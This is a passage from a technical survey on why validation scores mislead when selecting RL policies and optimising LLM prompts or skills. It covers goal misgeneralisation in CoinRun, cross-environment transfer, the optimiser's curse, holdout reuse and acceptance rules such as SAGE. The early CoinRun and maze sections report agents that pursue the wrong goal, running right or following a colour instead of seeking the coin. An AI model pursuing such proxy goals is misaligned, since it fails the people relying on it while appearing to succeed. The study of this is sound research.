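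*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to Procgen, a collection of 16 games. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. In another experiment, agents that always met the levels in the same order learned to complete the first several, which looked like progress. When the order became random, their scores showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

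New levels from the same generator were enough to show that the policies trained on few levels were too narrow, but such levels can't be used to detect a policy's reliance on a feature shared by every level the generator produces.

### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels, far more than needed to close the ordinary gap between training and test performance, and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin. They had learned to go right instead of to collect the coin. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

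Validation levels with the coin at the end could not have revealed this, however many were used, because running to the end and collecting the coin earn the same reward on all of them. The training data left the goal underspecified for the same reason. Even when a test moves the coin, the score alone can mislead. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the agent got the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 levels. A crude program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.5%, because the coin is often in its path. Most of the agent's apparent success therefore did not require pursuing the coin, and its small advantage could have come from avoiding monsters.

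Langosco and colleagues then made the wall at the end of the level permeable to test whether the agent had learned to run right or to head for the wall. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it carried on through. In a maze experiment, the reward in training was a yellow line, and the test offered a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had mostly learned the colour.

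Armstrong and colleagues, who were promoting their company's proprietary method, found a way to use unlabelled levels. Their program compared training levels with new ones and produced two candidate goals, corresponding to reaching the end and getting the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at one image for each. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels. The method resembles looking for instances where several learned procedures disagree, and it works only if one of the candidates is the right goal.

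A little variety in training can also help. In Langosco and colleagues' experiment, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find them anywhere in the level. But in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the agent kept heading for the usual corner unless the cheese had appeared over quite a large area in training.

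*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why rare exceptions in training may not stop a policy from learning the wrong goal. It calls a level distinguishing if a policy can do as well as possible at the wrong goal there and still do badly at the right one. Let α be the share of training levels that are distinguishing, and suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1 and training stops once the average reward is within ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can still meet that standard. With α = 1%, for example, it could fail every distinguishing level and lower its average reward by at most 0.01. A validation average could hide the failure just as easily.

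Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied α from 0.001% to 10% in three simple maze games. With ordinary random sampling of levels, agents pursued the wrong goal in two of the games until α was around 10%, and in the third until it was around 1%. The researchers then tried training methods that select levels with high regret, which is the best achievable reward minus what the agent gets. A level where the cheese has moved and the agent ignores it has high regret, so the agent trains on such levels more often. In the game where the cheese was usually in one corner, every version of this method worked when α was 1%.

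The same search could supply validation levels, but it has two weaknesses. A program that only replays levels it has seen can't find a distinguishing level if none was among them, though a program that could create such levels by editing others succeeded even when α was zero. The program also has to estimate the best achievable reward, and in the most complex game, one method with poor estimates did worse than random sampling.

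### Language-model agents in new environments

Only the position of the coin changed in CoinRun, but a language-model agent may move to an environment with different tools, observations and goals. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 by reinforcement learning in one of five environments and tested them in all five. They scored each task as the average of eight attempts. The table shows changes from the model before reinforcement learning, in percentage points.

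| Training environment | 3B: same environment | 3B: average of the other four | 7B: same environment | 7B: average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | +78.6 | +4.9 | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | +72.6 | +6.3 | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| TextCraft (crafting items) | +59.4 | −0.7 | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| BabyAI (moving around a grid) | +24.7 | +1.4 | +21.8 | −3.2 |
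| SearchQA (questions with a search engine) | +18.1 | +4.7 | +14.9 | +5.9 |

In the training environment, the smaller model gained an average of 51 points and the larger one 41, but both gained only about 3 points in other environments. A larger gain in the training environment didn't reliably mean a larger gain in the others. Training the 7B model on SearchQA produced the smallest gain in the training environment but the second largest in the others.

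Averages also hid a serious regression on WebShop, where the 7B model's score fell from 28.6% to 10.3% after training on BabyAI. Xi and colleagues attribute this to the agent learning to rely on the list of available actions that BabyAI provides at every step. That may be part of the cause, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the same training raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.3% to 28.4%.

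Transfer was much better when only the difficulty changed. Training the 7B model on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%. Improvement on easy validation tasks would have correctly indicated improvement on hard ones, because the website and the available actions stayed the same.

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found that training in one environment usually lowered success in others. They trained Llama-3.1-8B in one of four environments, with three random seeds for each set-up, and tested it in the others. The model started from one of two checkpoints, both already given some training so that it could do the tasks at all. Success in the training environment rose by 20 to 61 points, but 16 of the 18 scores in other environments fell. From the first checkpoint, training on ALFWorld raised success there by 47 points and lowered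 success on WebShop from 34.4% to 15.2%. This checkpoint had only recently learned WebShop, in 20 training steps, so the loss may partly reflect how easily a new skill is forgotten. Xi and colleagues started from models without this earlier training, which may help explain why they saw small gains instead.

The size of an agent's gain in its training environment doesn't determine how much it loses in others. Liu and colleagues tested this by training an agent for longer on the puzzle game Sokoban, until the gain there was about 68 points, more than the gain from training on ALFWorld or WebShop. The Sokoban agent still did better in unseen environments than agents trained on the other two.

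Liu and colleagues reduced the losses in unseen environments by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the observations during training. Average success in those environments rose by 1 to 5 points in all six set-ups, but remained below that of the starting checkpoint.

Policies can also do worse on new types of task within a familiar environment. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025), agents learned four types of household chore in ALFWorld. Those trained with standard reinforcement learning succeeded on 68% to 96% of new instances of those types, but on only 58% and 36% of two unseen types. One of the unseen types involves two objects and may be harder, so the drop may not all be a failure to generalise. Meta-RL, a training method designed to encourage exploration, averaged 94% on the familiar types against 83% for standard training, and 66% against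 47% on the unseen ones. Validation on the familiar types would therefore still have identified the better training method.

The rankings also agreed in robot control. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier results in which reinforcement learning achieved about 94% success in familiar scenes and 75% in unfamiliar ones, compared with 78% and 55% for training on demonstrations. When the researchers repeated the experiment, reinforcement learning again did better in both. Testing in familiar scenes correctly identified the better method but overstated its success in unfamiliar scenes by about 19 points.

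Tests similar to the training data were a worse guide to performance on unfamiliar questions when models answered written questions about what people know and believe. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning greatly improved scores on the kinds of question used in training. On a held-out benchmark, the trained models scored 57% to 62%, compared with 59% before training. In one case, training on one set of questions reduced accuracy on another from 27% to 14.5%.

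A small test in the new environment can be enough to detect large damage. In Xi and colleagues' experiment, choosing an agent for WebShop by its gain in its own training environment would have favoured the 7B model trained on BabyAI over the one trained on SearchQA. On WebShop, the BabyAI agent scored 10.3% and the SearchQA agent 47.1%. About 70 WebShop tasks would have given an 80% chance of detecting even the smaller gap between the BabyAI agent and the untrained model, which scored 28.6%.

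## What repeated selection does to a validation score

A validation set can cover the right kinds of instance and still give a score that is too high. The error bars and sample sizes given earlier apply to a single procedure fixed before scoring. An optimiser scores many candidates on the same set, keeps the best, and often uses the results to write the next candidates.

### The best of many scores

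Suppose the airline writes 20 refund prompts that would each get 70% of tickets right in the long run, and scores each one on its own random sample of 40 tickets. The standard error of each score is 7.2 points, so one prompt may score 62.5% and another 80%. Each score is unbiased, because good and bad luck balance out over many samples. But the airline keeps the prompt with the highest score, and luck has almost certainly pushed that score above 70%.

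For k equally good candidates with independent scores, the winner's score is too high by about

bias = κₖ × standard error

where κₖ is the average value of the largest of k draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.03 for 4 candidates, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. With 20 prompts, the bias is 1.87 × 7.2, or about 13 points, so the airline would expect 83% accuracy and get 70%. J. E. Smith and R. L. Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006.

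Real candidates differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead over the average candidate is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give that part as

s² / (s² + e²)

where s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true accuracies and e is the standard error of each score. If s is 3 points and e is 7.2, the real part is 15%. The best of 20 prompts would then lead the average prompt by 14.6 points on validation but by only 2.2 points in use. Picking the top prompt is still the best choice the airline can make with these scores, as long as it doesn't expect the whole 14.6 points.

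### Scoring every candidate on the same instances

Optimisers usually score all their candidates on the same instances, so the errors in those scores are correlated. If the 40 tickets happen to be easy, all 20 scores rise and no prompt gains an advantage. That shared error averages out over different samples of tickets. The bias comes only from luck that the candidates don't share. Two prompts that succeed and fail on the same tickets always tie, so choosing between them adds no bias.

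For equally good candidates, the bias depends on the churn between any two of them, as a share of all instances:

bias = κₖ × √(churn / 2n)

If results are independent and accuracy is 70%, the churn is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%, which gives the same 13 points as before. The table shows the bias in points for 40 instances. Four times as many instances would halve every figure.

| Churn between candidates | Best of 4 | Best of 20 | Best of 100 |
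|---|---|---|---|
| 42% (independent results) | 7 | 13 | 18 |
| 20% | 5 | 9 | 13 |
| 10% | 4 | 7 | 9 |

Rewrites of one prompt tend to resemble each other, so their measured gains share some error. In Hu and Tang's experiments, 44% to 60% of the error variance in a rewrite's measured gain was specific to that rewrite. The selection bias is therefore roughly a quarter to a third smaller than it would be if the errors were independent.

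The same gain can therefore be convincing in one search but not in another. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, estimated how large a gain chance alone would produce. They took the difference in score between the selected candidate and the starting one on each validation problem and subtracted the average difference. They then flipped the signs at random to simulate k candidates and kept the best one, repeating this 20,000 times.

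With the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, SkillOpt scored 20 candidates on 50 competition mathematics problems. Its best candidate gained 6.0 points, but the gain on the test set was only 0.4. In a simulation of chance alone, the median gain was 6.2 points. GEPA also gained 6.0 points, but it scored only three candidates, on 100 problems from the same benchmark. In a simulation of that search, chance produced a gain of more than 4.9 points only 5% of the time, and GEPA's test score rose by 4.4 points. The simulation ignores the similarity between successive candidates, so it probably overstates the gains from chance.

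Selection noise doesn't explain every validation gain that fails to carry over to the test set. With another model, Qwen3.8-27B, SkillOpt raised its validation score on HotpotQA from 62.0% to 77.6%, but the test score fell by 3.2 points. Giummarra and colleagues did not simulate that run. In their simulation with DeepSeek on the same task, chance gains exceeded 9.1 points only 5% of the time, so Qwen's 15.6-point gain probably had some other cause as well.

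### Candidates written from earlier results

The airline could have written all 20 of its prompts before scoring any of them. Most optimisers instead use earlier scores to write each new candidate, which is called adaptive reuse of the validation set. Each score contains a little information about the particular instances in the set, which the optimiser can exploit when it writes later candidates.

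Suppose a validation set has 40 yes-or-no questions, and a program writes 100 rules that answer at random. The best rule will score about 70%. Suppose the program then reverses every rule that scored below 50% and lets all 100 rules vote on each question. After the reversals, each rule is right on about 56% of the 40 questions on average, and the majority vote is right on about 90%. On new questions, the best rule and the vote are both right half the time. The vote scores higher on validation because it uses all 100 scores instead of one.

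*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) states that the largest error for k candidates chosen in advance and scored on n instances is of the order of √(log k / n). With adaptive reuse, it can be of the order of √(k / n), which grows much faster with k. This is because an adaptive optimiser in effect searches all the candidates it might have produced, not only those it did produce. For example, a score on 40 instances has 41 possible values, so a program that responds differently to each value could, after 19 scores, have arrived at any of 41¹⁹ versions of its twentieth candidate.

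Hu and Tang measured how much ordinary optimisation inflates a selection score. In their preregistered experiment, small Qwen models spent 20 rounds revising an instruction for classification or mathematics tasks. Each round produced four rewrites, and the best one replaced the current instruction if it scored higher on a fixed selection set. The rewrites drew on failures from a separate pool, so the selection set affected later rewrites only by determining which instruction was kept. The final selection score was higher than accuracy on 600 held-out instances by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection instances, and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

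Reuse can also limit the inflation. Once a loop has kept a lucky instruction, every later candidate has to beat a score that is already too high. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. With 16 instances, the measured gain from replacing an already selected instruction was on average 5.2 points too high, while their model predicts 9.7 points for fresh instances. Lock-in would block some harmful changes but might also block real improvements, and the experiment doesn't show which effect is larger.

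Hu and Tang also compared GEPA's validation gains with its gains on 600 held-out instances. The tasks were TREC (sorting questions by type), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' queries) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The table shows the average gains in percentage points over repeated runs with 16 validation instances.

| Starting prompt | Task | Gain on validation | Gain on held-out instances |
|---|---|---|---|
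| Basic | TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Basic | Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| Basic | GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| GEPA's own best | TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| GEPA's own best | Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 |

The validation score is most misleading for the second starting prompt on TREC, where it rose by 25 points even though the prompt was already good and had little room to improve. With 256 validation instances and a basic starting prompt, the validation gains were within 3 points of the real ones. The larger set did not lead to better prompts, because GEPA could try far fewer candidates with the same number of runs. A small validation set can therefore be good enough for finding a prompt but useless for reporting how good the prompt is.

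### Thresholdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a way to reuse a validation set many times by limiting what each answer reveals. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, sits between the person or program writing candidates and the validation set, which they call the holdout set. Candidates can use the training set freely. For each candidate, Thresholdout does the following:

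1. It calculates the candidate's average score on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. It compares the difference between the two scores with a threshold, such as 4 points, plus some random noise.
3. If the difference is below the noisy threshold, it returns the training score. This reveals only that the two scores roughly agree.
4. If the difference is above it, the candidate seems to have overfitted the training set. Thresholdout returns the holdout score with more noise added, draws new noise for the threshold, and reduces a fixed budget by one.
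5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The noise hides the effect of any single holdout instance on the answers, a property called differential privacy. Later candidates therefore can't depend much on the quirks of individual instances, even if their author tries to exploit every answer. Only step 4 uses up the budget, so the number of candidates can be exponentially large in the size of the holdout set, as long as the number that overfit grows more slowly than the square of that size.

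Dwork and colleagues tested this on artificial data. The training and holdout sets each had 10,000 records, and every record had 10,000 random attributes and an independent random label of 1 or −1. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a vote. With an ordinary holdout set, the vote appeared to be over 63% accurate on both sets, although no classifier could do better than 50%. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within about 4 percentage points of the true accuracy. When the researchers made 20 of the attributes informative, the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

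The experiment shows that the method can work, but its settings were looser than the proof requires. Most prompt optimisers cannot meet the proof's conditions. The theorem requires about 1.1 million holdout instances to guarantee answers within 10 points for 20 candidates, with 95% confidence and a budget of one.

The looser settings would not work on a small set either. With 40 training and 40 validation instances and a true accuracy of 70%, the two scores differ by more than 4 points about 70% of the time, even for a prompt that has not overfitted. Thresholdout would soon use up its budget on these chance differences. One instance in 40 also changes the score by 2.5 points, and if Thresholdout's added noise were large enough to hide that, it would also hide most real improvements.

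Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*, also point out that the candidates that use up Thresholdout's budget are exactly those that overfit the training set, and a search may produce many of them. Their alternative reveals only whether each candidate passes a fixed test on the holdout set, and the search stops after one or a few passes. If it stops at the first pass, every earlier answer was "fail", so the answers reveal almost nothing about the holdout instances. The twentieth candidate is the one its author would have written for any holdout set on which the first 19 failed. The drawback is that optimisers no longer get the exact scores they use to compare candidates.

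A simpler remedy is to let the optimiser use its validation set freely, then score the starting and final procedures on fresh instances. When Hu and Tang did this with 64 fresh instances, the average bias disappeared and the typical error in the measured gain fell from 15.5 points to 5.7. The scoring took a tenth as many runs as a search with 16 selection instances. The remaining error is still as large as many real gains, so confirming a small improvement takes a few hundred instances. If no fresh instances are available, repeatedly splitting the existing ones, as *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) does, gives an estimate of how well the search procedure as a whole performs on new data.

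### An optimiser that reads the validation set

Some optimisers receive the validation instances as well as the scores. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) presents one in which GPT-5 rewrites a prompt up to three times. From the second round on, GPT-5 receives each validation question whose answer changed from wrong to right, or from right to wrong, after the previous rewrite, along with the correct answer. The paper tests this optimiser with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini on law, general knowledge, instruction following, mathematics and privacy tasks.

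Across the 17 runs that ended with an edited prompt, scores rose by an average of 7.9 points on validation and 5.2 points on the test set, so about two thirds of the validation gain carried over. Of the 12 prompts that improved on validation, nine also improved on the test set, and the other three each scored one question lower on it.

The evidence that gains were smaller on the test set than on validation is weak. The 2.7-point difference has a standard error of about 2.0, calculated from the 17 pairs of results, and six of the 17 prompts improved more on the test set. Each run used only one random seed and between 14 and 32 validation instances. In eight of the 17 runs, the program returned the last prompt regardless of its validation score, so selection can't be the only reason for any shortfall.

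The results on Hearsay, which asks whether a statement counts as hearsay under US law, show how little a small validation set can reveal. With GPT-4o-mini, accuracy rose from 68% to 80% on validation, a gain of three questions out of 25, but fell by 2 points on the test set. The new prompt changed 17 of the 49 test outcomes, correcting 8 answers and making 9 wrong. Mitra and Mahmud later ran the second and third rounds ten more times from the same first rewrite, and test accuracy fell by an average of 5 to 6 points. Because these runs also shared a test set, they are not ten independent confirmations.

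A separate experiment on Hearsay measured what happens when an optimiser can read the test questions. It used an earlier version of the program, one seed and 64 test questions. The starting prompt got 44 of them right (68.8%).

| Test questions during optimisation | Correct before | Correct after | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | 44 | 47 | 73.4% |
| Given to the optimiser | 44 | 61 | 95.3% |

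The difference of 14 questions is too large for the small sample alone to explain, though another seed might give a different figure. The optimiser's curse doesn't fully explain it either, because picking the best of a few prompts can only exploit lucky scores, while an optimiser that reads the questions and answers can write instructions to fit them. The 95.3% score doesn't show how accurate the prompt would be on new questions.

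### Evidence from heavily reused test sets

Two studies from 2019 found that popular machine learning benchmarks had mostly remained useful, even though researchers had tuned models on the same test sets for years. Worst-case theory suggests that this much reuse should have made the benchmarks useless long ago.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 competitions on the website Kaggle. Kaggle splits each test set in two. Competitors see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, and the private part decides the winner. If reusing the public part caused overfitting, public scores would be higher than private ones. But in the most popular competitions scored by accuracy, with up to 35,000 submissions each, the two scores stayed close. Even among the top tenth of submissions, the gap was typically less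 than 1 point.

Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test set and found that later models kept their advantage on the new images. They found the same on CIFAR-10, a smaller image dataset, where each point gained on the old test set came with about 1.7 points on the new one. But they could not rule out that reusing the old test set had inflated every model's score by a similar amount, which would leave the ranking unchanged. The Kaggle study is better evidence on this point because most of its public and private sets were random splits of the same data, so they should be equally difficult.

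More recent evidence from automated tuning is less reassuring. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) looked at searches for the best settings of a learning algorithm and found that tuning too closely to the validation score did at least some harm in about 40% of the runs.

Researchers have proposed several reasons why reuse did so little damage to the large benchmarks:

- Models make similar mistakes. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet classifiers and found that two of them were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with 62% if their mistakes were independent. The churn between models was therefore 15% instead of 38%, which by the formula above would reduce the selection bias by more than a third.
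- Researchers mostly build on models that beat the previous best and ignore the rest. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt showed that this reduces how much information the test set gives away. Their Ladder algorithm makes it an explicit rule for competitions.
- The models that researchers actually test are a small part of all possible models. They all come from similar training methods and must also do well on the training set, which leaves less room to fit the test set by luck.
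- Many of these tasks have a large number of possible answers. Vitaly Feldman and colleagues found evidence that this makes it harder to overfit a test set through reuse.

These explanations are compatible, and the evidence doesn't show how much each one contributes. Test set size also matters. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) notes that machine learning test sets typically have at least ten thousand instances, so scoring many models fixed in advance causes little concern.

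### Validation sets of 20 to 50 instances

A small validation set lacks the protection that size provides. The table shows the bias for the best of 20 independent candidates that all have a true accuracy of 70%.

| Validation instances | Bias, in points |
|---|---|
| 20 | 18 |
| 40 | 13 |
| 250 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 0.9 |
| 50,000 | 0.4 |

Rewrites of one prompt often agree, which reduces the inflation in the best candidate's score, but not by enough when the validation set is so small. Even if any two candidates differed on only 10% of instances, the best of 20 would score about 7 points too high on a set of 40.

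The other explanations carry over less well. An optimiser that keeps only improvements behaves somewhat like the Ladder, but on 40 instances one lucky answer counts as an improvement of 2.5 points. Some optimisers also use much more information than the best score so far. SkillOpt shows its proposing model how far each rejected edit lowered the score, and Mitra and Mahmud's program shows the questions. The range of possible candidates is also wide, because a prompt can contain special rules for individual cases. Having many possible answers did not prevent the problem in Hu and Tang's experiments either. With 16 instances, the final scores were still far too high on TREC, which has 50 categories, and Banking77, which has 77.

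The Kaggle study gives little reason to trust small sets. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 test instances as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting through reuse. Five competitions had unusually large differences between public and private scores. The researchers treated three of these as outliers, partly because their public or private set had only 90 to 209 instances. Even those sets were larger than the 20 to 50 instances that many prompt optimisers use.

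## Rules for accepting a change on noisy evidence

The most common acceptance rule is to keep a change if it raises the validation score. SkillOpt (May 2026) applies this rule strictly and rejects ties. *SkillSpec* (October 2026) still used it for part of its training. Other programs are more lenient. *Branch2Skill* (2026) accepts any change that lowers none of its validation measures, and *Before the Next Rollout* (2026) accepts a change even if the average falls by as much as 5 points.

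### Keeping whatever scores higher

Yang and colleagues tested SkillOpt on 52 combinations of model, benchmark and harness. In all 52, its skills matched or beat every alternative, including skills written by people and prompts from GEPA. With GPT-5.5, the average score over six benchmarks rose from 58.8% without a skill to 82.3% with one. The six skills they examined in detail contained only one to four accepted edits each. They take this as evidence that the acceptance rule filters out bad edits. But one lucky high score could also have kept the number low by blocking later edits, so the low number doesn't show that the rule rejected the right ones.

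SkillOpt's main ablations removed several of its parts, such as its memory of rejected edits, but never the acceptance rule, so they don't show how much the rule contributed. *GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) does include that ablation. Its agent, running on gpt-oss-120b, learned skills for working with electronic health records. The agent passed 40.6% of test tasks without skills, 88.8% with skills that had passed the acceptance rule, and 63.5% when the program applied every proposed edit unchecked. When the program ran all the checks but chose an edit at random, the agent passed 67.2%, so most of the rule's benefit came from acting on the results, not from the extra runs.

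Checking changes is therefore worthwhile, but the common rule makes many mistakes on a small validation set. Suppose the set has 40 instances and a change alters the result on 20% of them on average. A change that has no effect on true accuracy still raises the validation score 43% of the time, and one that lowers true accuracy by 5 points raises it 18% of the time.

More runs reduce these errors. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) uses the strict version of the common rule but runs each validation task eight times. It estimates that a change with a true gain of 1 point passes 81% of the time, and one with a true loss of 1.5 points passes 10% of the time. It also argues against requiring statistical significance, because the program must end up with one version or the other. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, it makes sense to pick the version with the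 higher score, however small the difference.

### Whether a strict check makes a change safe

Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong (2026), in *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection*, make a stronger claim for the strict rule. They argue that an agent that commits only to changes that improve its held-out score can't do worse than an agent that never changes. Their program, RSEA, rewrites a set of notes that the agent reads before each task:

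1. It scores the agent without notes on the validation set and records this as the best score so far.
2. The agent attempts some practice tasks with its current notes, and the model rewrites the notes based on the results.
3. The program scores the new notes on the validation set. If they do at least as well as the current notes, they replace them.
4. If the new notes also score strictly higher than the best score so far, the program saves them as the best version.
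5. After the last round, it returns the best version, or no notes at all if nothing beat the original agent.

The researchers then removed the held-out check on ALFWorld, the simulation of household chores, and let the program select notes by their score on the practice tasks. With the selected notes, the agent scored 100% on those tasks and 66.7% on the test set. The 33-point gap measures how much the practice score overstated test performance. The test score was only 0.6 points lower than with the check (67.3%). Without notes, the agent scored 63.6%, so even the unchecked notes seem to have helped a little.

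Nguyen and colleagues also point to Dynamic Cheatsheet, which updates its notes without a held-out check. It scored 0.136 on the shopping benchmark WebShop, compared with 0.429 for an agent with no notes. But AWM, which stores workflows from successful runs, has no held-out check either, and it scored highest, at 0.460. These methods differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that the missing check caused Dynamic Cheatsheet's low score.

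The promise of never doing worse holds for the measured validation score, because step 4 replaces the saved version only with one that scored higher, but it doesn't hold for true accuracy. Suppose RSEA writes four sets of notes and none of them has any effect. Luck then determines which of the five versions scores highest, so, ignoring ties, the program returns one of the useless sets four times out of five. If the notes were slightly harmful, it would still often return one of the four sets.

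On two of the four benchmarks, RSEA scored below the agent without notes. It solved 4 of 30 tasks instead of 5 on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, and 24 of 60 instead of 25 on a customer-service benchmark. A difference of one task is well within the noise, but tests this small could also miss a real loss of several points. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers the validation score and may fail on a test set when the validation set is small.

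### Weighing gains against regressions

The common rule uses only the average score, so it can accept a change that makes the agent fail on a whole class of instances. Suppose the airline's validation set now includes six partly flown tickets among its 60 instances. Under its current instructions, the agent correctly refuses to refund those six but wrongly refuses 12 of the others. With the 24-hour rule, it gets all 12 right but wrongly refunds all six. The score rises from 48 out of 60 to 54 out of 60, so the common rule accepts the change.

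Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, propose a rule that counts gains and regressions separately. Write w for the number of gains, ℓ for the number of regressions and s for the number of instances that the current skill solves. SAGE accepts a change only if it meets three conditions:

- The gains outweigh the regressions, w − λℓ > 0, where the weight λ is at least 1. With λ = 2, each regression cancels two gains.
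- The gains are too numerous to be luck. The rule calculates a p-value and requires it to be below a chosen level α.
- The change breaks at most a share τ of the instances that the current skill solves, ℓ/s ≤ τ.

To calculate the p-value, SAGE assumes that the change only breaks even in the long run. The weighted gains and regressions balance when the share of changed results that are gains is

q = λ/(1 + λ)

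which is one half for λ = 1 and two thirds for λ = 2. The p-value is the probability of getting w or more gains out of w + ℓ changed results if each is a gain with probability q. For λ = 1 this is the one-sided version of McNemar's exact test. Five gains and three regressions give

p = (56 + 28 + 8 + 1)/256 = 0.36

while eight gains and no regressions give p = 1/256 = 0.004. Seven gains and one regression give p = 0.035 if λ = 1, but about 0.20 if λ = 2.

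In the refund example, 12 gains and six regressions give p = 0.12 with λ = 1, so the change fails at the usual level of 0.05. If the airline tested 600 tickets with the same proportions, there would be 120 gains and 60 regressions, p would be below 0.00001, and the change would pass. The test only guards against mistaking luck for improvement, and the 24-hour rule does decide more of these tickets correctly. Either of the other two conditions would reject the change. With λ = 2, the regressions cancel the gains. With a cap of τ = 10%, the change fails because it breaks 12.5% of the tickets that the agent already handles correctly.

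Wang and colleagues compared SAGE with SkillOpt's rule on five benchmarks with four models each, using the same program to propose edits for both rules. The table shows their results for DeepSeek-V4, in percent. The regression rate is the share of already solved instances that an accepted edit breaks.

| Benchmark | Regression rate, common rule | Regression rate, SAGE | Final score, common rule | Final score, SAGE |
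|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMath (research-level mathematics) | 36.5 | 0.0 | 34.15 | 48.78 |
| OfficeQA (questions about documents) | 42.8 | 0.0 | 32.93 | 45.12 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 16.6 | 0.0 | 47.56 | 51.22 |
| SearchQA (trivia with search results) | 4.8 | 3.7 | 81.71 | 84.15 |
| ALFWorld | 2.5 | 1.9 | 66.58 | 72.92 |

SAGE had the lower regression rate in 19 of the 20 settings and tied in the other. Its final score was higher in all 20, by an average of 8.7 points. Comparing results instance by instance accounted for 6.2 of those points, and adding the significance test accounted for the other 2.5.

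The final scores are better evidence than the regression rates, because a rule that accepts no changes also has a regression rate of zero, and the paper doesn't report how many edits each rule accepted or how the starting skills scored. Some of the regressions under the common rule may also be noise. The final scores are consistent across models, but the paper doesn't give confidence intervals for them. Wang and colleagues also tuned λ, α and τ on held-out data, while the common rule has no parameters to tune.

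They describe SAGE as accepting a subset of the edits that the common rule would accept. This is true for any single edit to a given skill. But once the two rules disagree, the program continues from a different skill in each run and proposes different edits, so a SAGE run can end up with improvements that were never proposed in the other run.

### Regression budgets

SAGE's cap is a regression budget, a limit on how many working instances a change may break. GRASP has a stricter one. It draws up to 36 tasks from earlier in training, half that the agent failed and half that it passed, and reruns them all with the current skills and with each of up to four proposed edits. Compared with the current skills, an edit must fix more tasks than it breaks, and it must cause no more failures among the previously passed tasks than the current skills do in the same rerun.

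Without the second condition, the pass rate on test tasks fell from 88.8% to 81.8%. The size of this effect is uncertain because scores varied by several points between runs and the ablation had only three runs. If the best edit causes any regressions, GRASP also prompts the model to restrict the conditions under which the skill applies, and it keeps the revision only if it scores higher and stays within the budget.

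A strict budget also rejects harmless changes. Suppose the agent passes each of 18 previously solved tasks 95% of the time, and an edit has no effect on them. The edited version will fail more tasks than the current one about a third of the time, by chance.

In *HarnessEvolve*, Jiang, Chu and colleagues (2026) allow for this noise with a tolerance. Their program accepts a change if it does at least as well on the current batch of 40 tasks and loses no more than 2.5 points, or one task in 40, on either of the last two batches. Small losses can still add up. Ten accepted changes could each break one task of the same kind, and the program stops checking each batch after two more. Jiang and colleagues limit this build-up by scoring all the accepted versions on a separate validation set after each pass through the data and continuing from the best.

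*StraTune* (2026) requires a change to cause no more regressions than gains and to achieve a minimum improvement. It saves changes that fall just short of that minimum and compares them with the current skill again at the end.

### A test that works by betting

SAGE's test needs a fixed number of instances. If a program checked the p-value after every instance and stopped once it fell below 0.05, a useless change would have many chances to pass. Running every candidate on the whole set avoids this but wastes runs on changes that are obviously good.

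ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, uses a test that a program can check as often as it likes. It works like a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets half of it on each changed result being a gain:

1. The program runs the current and the changed procedure on the same instance. If both pass or both fail, it moves on to the next instance.
2. After a gain, it multiplies the wealth by 1.5. After a regression, it multiplies it by 0.5.
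3. If the wealth reaches 20, it accepts the change and stops.
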